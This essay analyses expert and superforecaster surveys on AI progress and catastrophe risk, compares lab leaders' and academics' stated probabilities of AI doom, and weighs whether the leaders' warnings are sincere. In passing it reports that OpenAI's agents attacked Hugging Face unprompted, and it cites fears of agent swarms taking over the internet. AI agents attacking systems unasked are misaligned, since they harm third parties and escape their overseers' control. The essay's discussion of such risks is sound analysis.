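Murphy and colleagues count ten AI labs as "top", based on the computing power used to train their largest models. Staff at these labs made up 18% of the people the organisers invited but only 8% of those who responded. To correct for this, the organisers gave lab staff's answers more weight, which raised their share to 16%. They also adjusted for age, experience, region and ties to effective altruism, and none of their main results changed much.

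This is weak evidence that lab staff agree with the rest of the panel. Even if every lab employee gave a higher answer than everyone else, raising their share of the panel from 8% to 16% would only move the panel's median from about the 54th to the 60th percentile of the other experts' answers. On many questions, a change that small would be hard to notice.

### Do company staff expect faster progress?

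The first three LEAP surveys mostly covered AI's abilities and uses, such as how well it will do mathematics and how many working hours it will assist with. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four categories of expert in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. It made 408 comparisons, six for each of 68 forecasts, and 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

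At the institute's threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences. The institute found 32 and calls that similar to chance, which is a little generous. Finding 32 would be unusual if the comparisons were independent, but the same people answered all the questions, so a few unusual respondents could produce several differences at once.

The institute also notes that this result doesn't fit the popular beliefs that economists are sceptical about AI progress and that AI company employees are especially optimistic about it. With 76 people in each group, the comparisons would probably have detected a large gap between industry staff and computer scientists, but could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation.

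A gap between frontier lab staff and academics would be harder still to detect, because lab staff are a minority of the industry group. If the 20 people at the five companies expected much faster progress than the other 56, the group's average would rise by only about a quarter of that difference. The significance tests also used unweighted answers, so they left out the extra weight given to lab staff.

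Lab leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does. The institute quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and summarises their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert on the panel gave a scenario of that kind a 23% chance by 2030. Others in the AI industry may not share the leaders' expectations, and LEAP can't show whether the leaders' own employees do.

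Superforecasters' predictions were also statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected more progress than experts in 4% of cases and less in 26%. For instance, the median expert thought autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%.

### How likely does the panel think a catastrophe is?

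In the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, again meaning that more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

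| AI causes a global catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Experts thought the pace of AI progress mattered much less for cybercrime than for the risk of mass death, much of which depends on AI becoming very capable. They expect cybercrime to be a serious problem even if progress is slow. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

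In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would increase the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of the world's people. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

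The survey also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's answers, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. A person who counts a war fought with AI-guided weapons as an AI catastrophe will give a higher estimate of AI risk than one who counts it as a war.

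A count of deaths leaves out risks such as permanent dictatorship. On a related question, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Authoritarian rule might not be permanent, so this isn't an estimate of existential risk, but it suggests that the 10% figure covers only some of what worries the panel.

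### A smaller disaster

The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. Experts gave a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts here, although AI experts had been much more worried than superforecasters about global catastrophe in the XPT. The two results are compatible. One bad transport accident can kill fifty people, so someone who expects AI to be used widely and to fail occasionally could give a disaster of that size a high probability and still think AI is very unlikely to kill hundreds of millions.

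Panelists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will be by 2035. Multiplying this by their estimates for 2050 gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

The institute's summary groups all the experts together and doesn't give superforecasters' probabilities for an AI-caused global catastrophe. It therefore doesn't show what the panel's frontier lab staff think about this risk, or whether industry staff are more worried than computer scientists or superforecasters. The agreement about AI progress described earlier doesn't answer these questions either.

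Even a full breakdown would give imprecise results for lab staff. By February 2026, the number of experts answering a survey had fallen to 231. If staff at the five companies dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, about 14 remained. In a group that small, two or three changed answers could noticeably move the median.

### A study of AI's economic effects

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues recruited AI company staff as a separate group. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 27 industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The industry staff came from companies that develop or apply frontier models, so not all of them were lab insiders.

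Participants divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student, and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
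- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or even days.

An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI could do, so participants did not have to assume that businesses would use it.

In most of their analyses, Karger and colleagues combine the industry staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The table lists the average probability each group gave to each scenario.

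| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy staff | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| US public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' estimates of the chance of rapid progress differed by only a few percentage points, but people within each group disagreed much more. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 5% and 20%, and the middle half of the public gave estimates between 5% and 25%.

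The 16.1% figure combines industry and policy staff, so it doesn't show whether the two groups differed. An average of 22% among industry staff and 10% among policy researchers would produce nearly the same result as everyone answering about 16%. Karger and colleagues also caution that the results for every group except economists describe the people they recruited and may not represent the wider population.

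LEAP used a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its results can be compared with these. LEAP also reports computer scientists' results separately, though it again combines industry and policy staff.

| Group | Median probability of rapid progress, Karger and colleagues | Median probability of rapid progress, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy staff | 15% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 15% |
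| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| US public | 19% | 20% |

In LEAP, industry and policy staff thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than computer scientists did, but the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal. The middle half of industry and policy staff gave answers between 12% and 30%, and the middle half of computer scientists gave answers between 10% and 25%. These figures all treat the answers as probabilities. Critics have disputed that reading because the question asked people to predict how a panel would judge AI progress.

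### Expected pace and danger at a given pace

A person's overall estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how likely they think each scenario is and how dangerous they think it would be. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and thinks the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 60% of 10% plus 40% of 2%, which is 6.8%. If they gave rapid progress only a 20% chance, the estimate would be 3.6%. The 10% and 2% are the median expert's answers in LEAP's risk survey, while the 60% and 20% are illustrative.

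The next table adds a third person, who agrees with the first about the pace of progress but thinks AI is half as dangerous at any pace. All the probabilities of rapid progress are made up, as are the third person's risk estimates.

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk otherwise | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
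| Cleo | 60% | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |

Ben and Cleo have almost the same overall estimate, but for different reasons. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, Ana and Ben should both raise their estimates to 10%, while Cleo should raise hers only to 5%. A survey of overall estimates alone couldn't distinguish Ben from Cleo, or show whose estimate would move closer to Ana's after new evidence about AI's abilities.

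With these conditional risks, a person's overall estimate must be between 2% and 10%, however likely they think rapid progress is. Differences in expected pace alone can therefore make one person's estimate at most five times another's. In the XPT, AI experts' median estimate of the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 5.6 times superforecasters'. If LEAP's conditional estimates applied to both groups, differences in expected pace couldn't fully explain that gap.

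Small differences in how fast people expect AI to progress have little effect on the overall risk estimate. Using the same risk estimates of 10% and 2%, computer scientists' median of 15% for rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.2%, and the 23% from industry and policy staff gives 3.8%. If industry staff turned out to be much more or less worried than academics, it would probably be mainly because the two groups disagree about how dangerous powerful AI is.

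A rough calculation from LEAP's results puts the panel's overall estimate of the risk by 2100 between about 4% and 8%. At the launch, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The risk survey's summary gives no figure for the risk under moderate progress, but it presumably lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. The calculation is crude because it mixes averages with medians and uses surveys almost a year apart.

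### Do people disagree more about pace or about effects?

Karger and colleagues found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. In AI experts' forecasts of US economic growth in 2050, about 68% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty, 31% from disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario, and 0.4% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

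AI experts and economists had similar expectations about the pace of progress but disagreed about growth if progress was rapid. In that scenario, the median forecast for annual growth by 2050 was 5.3% among AI experts, 4% among superforecasters and 3.5% among economists.

Growth forecasts are a poor substitute for risk estimates. Someone might predict low growth because they think businesses will be slow to use AI, or because they fear it will cause a disaster. Some participants mentioned existential risk as something that could reduce growth if AI progress is rapid.

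The 0.4% probably also understates the importance of disagreement about pace. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so any disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two people who both assume slow progress until then may expect very different AI systems by 2050, and their growth forecasts will differ partly for that reason.

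The same problem affects LEAP's estimates for 2100. Even if progress is slow until 2030, AI could become extremely powerful in the following 70 years. The median expert's 2% therefore includes some risk from rapid progress later in the century, and people's answers may differ because they disagree about when that progress will happen.

The difference between 2% and 10% also may not measure how much risk faster progress would cause. Karger and colleagues warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. For example, a panelist might think rapid progress is most likely if governments fail to regulate AI. Part of the extra risk in her rapid-progress forecast would then come from weak regulation, and slowing AI down without improving regulation might reduce the risk by less than her forecasts suggest.

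LEAP panelists estimate both the pace of AI progress and the risk at each pace, so their answers should eventually show how much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from different expectations about progress and how much from different views of the risk at a given pace. Breaking the results down by employer would be especially useful for interpreting lab staff's answers, because their experience with unreleased models should help them judge how fast AI is advancing but may help less in judging whether society could control a far more capable system.

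The panel has underestimated AI progress in at least one case. In a survey that ended in December 2025, the experts' median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

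One benchmark is limited evidence, and a reader of the institute's post pointed out that this one had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three between them. But if experts have generally underestimated how fast AI is improving, they should give more weight to their own forecasts for rapid progress. That would move the median expert's overall estimate closer to 10%, even if no one changed their view of how dangerous powerful AI would be.

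## How do lab leaders' stated probabilities compare with prominent academics'?

Lab leaders who have given a probability of AI catastrophe put it between 10% and 25%. Estimates from prominent academics run from close to zero to above 99%, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave numbers in the same range as the lab leaders. Which group looks more worried depends on who is included in each, and moving one person can reverse the answer.

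In September 2026, neither of the two most prominent lab leaders would give a probability of AI catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had given several estimates before, said the risk depends on what companies and governments do next.

### Who said what, and when

The table covers people who run companies that train frontier models, and academics who have taken a public position on the risk. It omits Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, so the ranges describe only the people listed.

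| Speaker | Post at the time | When and where | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | July 2023, *Fortune* | AI "will go wrong" | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 17 September 2025, Axios summit | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | September 2026, CNN | Something goes wrong | "Very low" on the right path, higher on the wrong one |
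| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 30 July 2026, TMZ | AI wipes out humanity | "Very low", no number |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 11 September 2026, *Fortune* | Extinction by the end of the decade | No number, but 10% would be unacceptable |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | "P(doom) scenarios" | No number, but the risk is "pretty high" |
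| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | Undated | P(doom), undefined | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, no company post | Undated, after he left Google | AI ends humanity within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | Undated | P(doom), undefined | 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Professor, University of Louisville | Undated | Existential catastrophe | 99–99.99% |
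| Yann LeCun | Professor, New York University, and a company post | Undated | P(doom), undefined | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Amodei's first figure comes from an interview with Fortune (2023), in which he also guessed that things would go really well. The second comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He said he hated the term P(doom), then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, leaving no room for outcomes in between, so he seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than estimating the chance of any particular disaster. Axios explains P(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words cover much more than extinction.

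The figures for Musk, Hinton, Bengio and Yampolskiy are second-hand. Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) puts Musk's estimate at 10% to 20%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts it at around 20%. Neither article gives the date of his estimate or the question he was answering. The Axios article also puts Hinton's estimate at 10% to 20%, and The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* adds a time span of 30 years. Bengio's 20% is from the list that Grey and Segerie published.

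Such lists are better as leads than as data because they can give different figures for the same person. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99% in Field's paper, 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list and 99.99% in the Axios article. Although the percentages are close, the implied chance of avoiding catastrophe ranges from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

LeCun's view also changes in retelling. Field describes his probability as effectively zero. In the remark that Axios quotes, LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess and says only that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Someone could agree with that remark and still think the risk worth worrying about. Superforecasters in the XPT gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, so someone who accepted that figure and thought AI a tenth as likely to cause one would put the AI risk at 0.4%.

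### How much depends on who is included?

Among the people who gave numbers, the lab leaders' estimates range from 10% to 25% and the academics' from 10% to 99.99%. Including LeCun extends the academics' range almost to zero. The two groups differ more in how widely their estimates vary than in how high they are.

Unsurprisingly, no lab leader gives a very high number. Anyone who thought catastrophe nearly certain would struggle to explain why they were building the technology, so people with Yampolskiy's opinion rarely run labs. People who think the risk is negligible don't have this problem, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta for years while dismissing talk of extinction. But leaders who think the risk is small may describe it in words, as Altman did, and so be missing from lists of P(doom) values. Such lists probably make lab leaders as a group look more worried than they are.

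A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. It uses Amodei's latest estimate (25%), the midpoints of Musk's and Hinton's ranges (15% each), Bengio's 20% and about 99% for Yampolskiy. The values for Altman (1%, based on his "very low") and LeCun (zero) are guesses.

| Who is included | Lab leaders' median | Academics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who gave a number | 20% | 20% |
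| The same, with LeCun added as an academic | 20% | 17.5% |
| The same, with Altman added too | 15% | 17.5% |
| Altman and LeCun included, Yampolskiy left out | 15% | 15% |
| Everyone, with LeCun counted as a lab leader | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone, with LeCun and Hinton counted as lab leaders | 15% | 59.5% |

Lab leaders' probabilities are slightly higher than academics' in the second row, about equal in the first and fourth, and lower in the others. Each person's estimate stays the same from row to row. The 59.5% in the last row is the midpoint between the estimates of Bengio and Yampolskiy, the only academics left.

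LeCun is the hardest person to classify. He was a professor at New York University the whole time he worked for Meta, which he left in late 2025, and he still was when he then founded a company, AMI Labs. He counts as a lab insider if he made his remark about nuclear war while at Meta, but probably not if he made it afterwards, since a new start-up is not yet a frontier lab. Axios calls him the founder of AMI Labs, as he was when the article appeared, but he may have made the remark before then.

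Hinton is easier to classify as an academic, because he gave his estimate after leaving Google in 2023. He could still count as an insider if the aim is to study what people learn inside labs, since he spent about a decade at one. Moving him would hardly change the lab leaders' range, because his 10% to 20% matches Musk's estimate and what Amodei said in 2023, but it would leave only one academic with an estimate close to the leaders'.

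### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

Amodei is the only lab leader here with dated numbers from different years. He gave a 10% or 20% chance of things going "wrong" in 2023 and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" in 2025. If his beliefs hadn't changed, he should have given the worse outcome a lower number, so the rise suggests he had become more worried. But the 2025 figure may have been the top of an old range, since Axios noted at the time that he had given 25% before, and both Axios and Shontell have credited him with a range of 10% to 25%.

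Amodei's descriptions of the danger changed more than his stated probabilities. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He also wrote in the essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

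By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

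Unlike a P(doom), the warning about the internet has a deadline, so people can check by September 2027 whether agents have become that capable. But it concerns a much smaller disaster than extinction, and someone could share Amodei's fear of a botnet while thinking extinction very unlikely.

The essay appeared days after Coxon resigned and Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he shared that assessment. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could Threaten Humanity*, Amodei agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he objected to a fixed percentage because it made the outcome sound like a roll of the dice. He said the chance of something going wrong was very low on the right path but "could be even higher than that" on the wrong one, apparently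 meaning higher than Hubinger's figure.

He also reinterpreted his old numbers, telling Cooper that he used to give unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to say that there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes this passage. If he meant the 25% that loosely, we can't infer much from it about whether he was more worried than Hinton, who gave 10% to 20%.

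An overall probability is still meaningful when the risk is split by path. Suppose the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of taking the wrong path should put the total at about 25%, while someone who thinks that chance is 10% should put it at about 6%. Amodei declined to estimate how likely companies and governments are to choose well.

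Forecasters routinely estimate other people's choices, and the XPT's participants had to do so to answer the question about 2100. A chief executive would also have to forecast his company's decisions and his own public statements. If he announced that the world would probably choose badly, rivals might see less point in holding back. Amodei's remark about self-fulfilling beliefs suggests he has thought about this. His reason for declining is sensible for someone trying to influence the outcome, but it makes his view harder to compare with an academic's.

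Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and wrote that he had held this view since before Anthropic existed. He thought people could make the risks very small with the right choices. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Altman's statements are harder to rank. In June, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his old remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this is a probability above 50%, which would make him the most pessimistic lab leader on the list, but it sounds like a joke.

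On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a TMZ reporter asked Sam Altman for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He called it "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September, he told *Fortune* that a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. The 10% came from the question, though some headlines made it look like his estimate. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports him saying that companies should not run a risk of that size, whether it was "10 or eight or six", and that he believed they could avoid it.

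So Altman stopped offering "very low" as reassurance, though he did not withdraw it. In the same interview he said that no lab had solved alignment. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he also said Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, was not an existential threat. These statements are consistent if he thinks the danger comes from later models and that people can still avoid it, which is close to Amodei's position.

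Other leaders commented on the speed of AI development without estimating risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that the company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's first essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its proposals the right path. Leaders could support slowing down whether they put the risk at 2% or 30%, so these endorsements don't show that their estimates had converged.

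### Reasons for refusing to give a number

Some people refuse to give a probability because they think it would be false precision. Gold (2026), a software engineer, makes this case against Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold argues that when the head of a safety team says "10%", the public takes it as an expert's measurement, and that no such expertise exists.

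Hinton gives a number, though he told CNN, in an interview that Axios quotes, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and only reporting a gut feeling. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, and Altman told TMZ that people with an exact number must be better at statistics or prediction than he is. All three therefore doubt that anyone can know the probability precisely, but they differ on how large the risk is and whether a guess is worth sharing.

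People who decline to give a number may have a high estimate or a low one, which complicates comparisons between the groups. Pichai gave no number either, but he said in 2025 that he was optimistic about P(doom) scenarios even though the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Axios quotes him in shortened form, and it is unclear whether he meant that the risk is high before people act to reduce it.

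The same probability may also mean different things inside and outside the labs. In September 2026, Axios suggested that a P(doom) of 10% can be lab shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public compares it with the risks of planes and medicines, where a one-in-ten chance of disaster would be intolerable. Amodei's account of his earlier figures supports that interpretation.

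### Do the warnings cost the leaders anything?

People who believe the leaders are sincere can point out that a company normally loses money by calling its own product dangerous. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors every reason to question whether Anthropic could keep growing. Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, citing safety, and told *Fortune* that he would act against investors' interests if he had to.

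Amodei gave a figure of 10% or 20% in 2023, years before Anthropic filed to sell shares, so he didn't invent the risk for the listing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) also counted at least 10 people who had left the biggest AI companies because of grave worries about the technology. Their departures are evidence that such fears exist inside labs, though not direct evidence of what a chief executive believes.

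A sceptic can reply that the leaders have given up little so far. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step Anthropic took alone in September was to let outside evaluators into its offices. Slowing down depended on competitors and governments. Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones.

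Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, thought the wait was absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's first plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

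Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Other news could explain one morning's trading, but the rise makes it harder to argue that the warning hurt the company financially. The September calls to slow down may have hurt other companies more. OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026) reports that chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September because investors feared a slowdown.

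The leaders have sacrificed little so far, but that is weak evidence about whether they are sincere. Someone who believes that the risk is 25%, and that a rival would take over if he stopped, has a reason to keep building while warning everyone. Someone who believes the risk is 1% and likes the publicity could behave in much the same way.

### Could the warnings be advertising?

A product that might end the world must be very powerful, which makes it attractive to investors. Many people read Hubinger's post as an appeal to them, since it came weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios. The company's prospectus also contains claims of both danger and power. In it, Anthropic argued that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of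 existential risk*.

Hinton and Bengio, who have no frontier model to promote, give about the same estimates as Amodei and Musk. If lab leaders' estimates were marketing, they should be higher than those of people with nothing to sell. The similarity seems to me the best evidence against that explanation, although it covers only four people, and academics can also gain attention from alarming numbers. OpenAI would have had much the same marketing motive as Anthropic, yet Altman called the risk very low and said his company's flagship was not an existential threat.

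Marketing could influence when and how leaders state their estimates, even if it doesn't explain what they believe. A sincere estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe is more useful to a company in an interview about its technology than in a conversation with its insurers.

### Could they be a case for regulation?

Some critics also suspect that large labs describe AI as dangerous to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that such rules would let the incumbents write the law and, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) puts it, "close the club behind them". Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as both a positioning statement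 and a threat assessment.

Altman acknowledged the problem on a podcast in July, saying that any slowdown had to avoid looking like regulatory capture or collusion between labs, according to OKDiario. He also said he was terrified that people would use real fears about AI to argue that only a small group should have it. OpenAI would presumably belong to that group, so the remark goes against its commercial interest, but it is also what someone would say to deflect the accusation.

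Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer Saanya Ojha rejected the idea that he was protecting his market position, mainly because he takes opposing arguments seriously and concedes where he could be wrong. She was judging how he writes, though, and a skilled lobbyist might write just as fairly.

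The rules themselves are better evidence. By Le Pogam's own account, they would apply only to frontier labs, so a small start-up would be exempt unless it began to train frontier models. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and this rule would bind Anthropic first. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to hold back. A law that slowed every lab would protect Anthropic from losing ground through its own caution, which gives the company a commercial reason to want the law even if its leaders would support it anyway.

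Amodei's refusal to give a number fits either explanation. If he had been using a high P(doom) to lobby for rules, it would be odd to drop it as he began his strongest campaign for them. But saying that the risk is very low on the right path and high on the wrong one may be a better argument for regulation than his 25% estimate was, because it implies that regulation determines which path we take.

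### What about investors and lawyers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Within three months, both chief executives had declined to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Lawyers might well have told them to stop giving estimates, because US securities law restricts what a company can say in public while it prepares to sell shares, and a chief executive's offhand "25%" could be cited in a lawsuit.

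This may not explain the refusals. In September 2025, nine months before the filing, Amodei said he hated the term P(doom). He objects to treating disaster as a roll of the dice, a coherent view that he says he has held for a decade. Hubinger published his estimate, which he presented as a personal opinion, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Anthropic therefore either allowed its staff to give numbers or failed to prevent it, though lawyers have more reason to worry about a chief executive's words than about a researcher's.

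Lawyers also have a reason to lengthen a company's written warnings, because companies must disclose risks to investors and a thorough list helps protect the company if something goes wrong later. When Anthropic made its IPO filing public, it said that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

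The length of the warnings is a little more informative. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX also owns an AI lab, xAI, and its lawyers are presumably as careful as Anthropic's. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access, while nearly all of Anthropic's business depends on AI.

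Other critics think that leaders were playing down the danger before any lawyer had reason to intervene. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Amodei as saying in January that AI might kill everyone, but that people shouldn't take this too seriously or speak about it too plainly. He thought Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle between two extremes. If he is right, leaders' earlier numbers may also have been lower than their real estimates. This would be hard to tell from public statements alone, because a leader who lowered a 40% estimate to 25% would have given the same number as one who believed 25%.

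## What do lab employees' signatures on open letters show?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies published a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. No survey or forecasting panel includes nearly as many lab insiders. LEAP, for example, began with 20 people from five leading companies.

The signatures show that worry about losing control of AI extends well beyond safety teams and a few outspoken leaders, but not how likely the signers think a catastrophe is. None of the main open letters on AI risk since 2023 contains a probability, and people with very different estimates have signed the same letter.

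### Five letters before July 2026

The table lists what people endorsed by signing each of the main letters.

| Date | Letter | What signers endorsed | Is extinction mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | A six-month pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Not by name, but loss of control is |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Yes |
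| June 2024 | A Right to Warn | Protection for lab staff who raise concerns | Yes, as one possible outcome |
| September 2024 | Employee letter on SB 1047 | A California bill with safety duties for developers of the largest models | No, but biological weapons and cyberattacks are |
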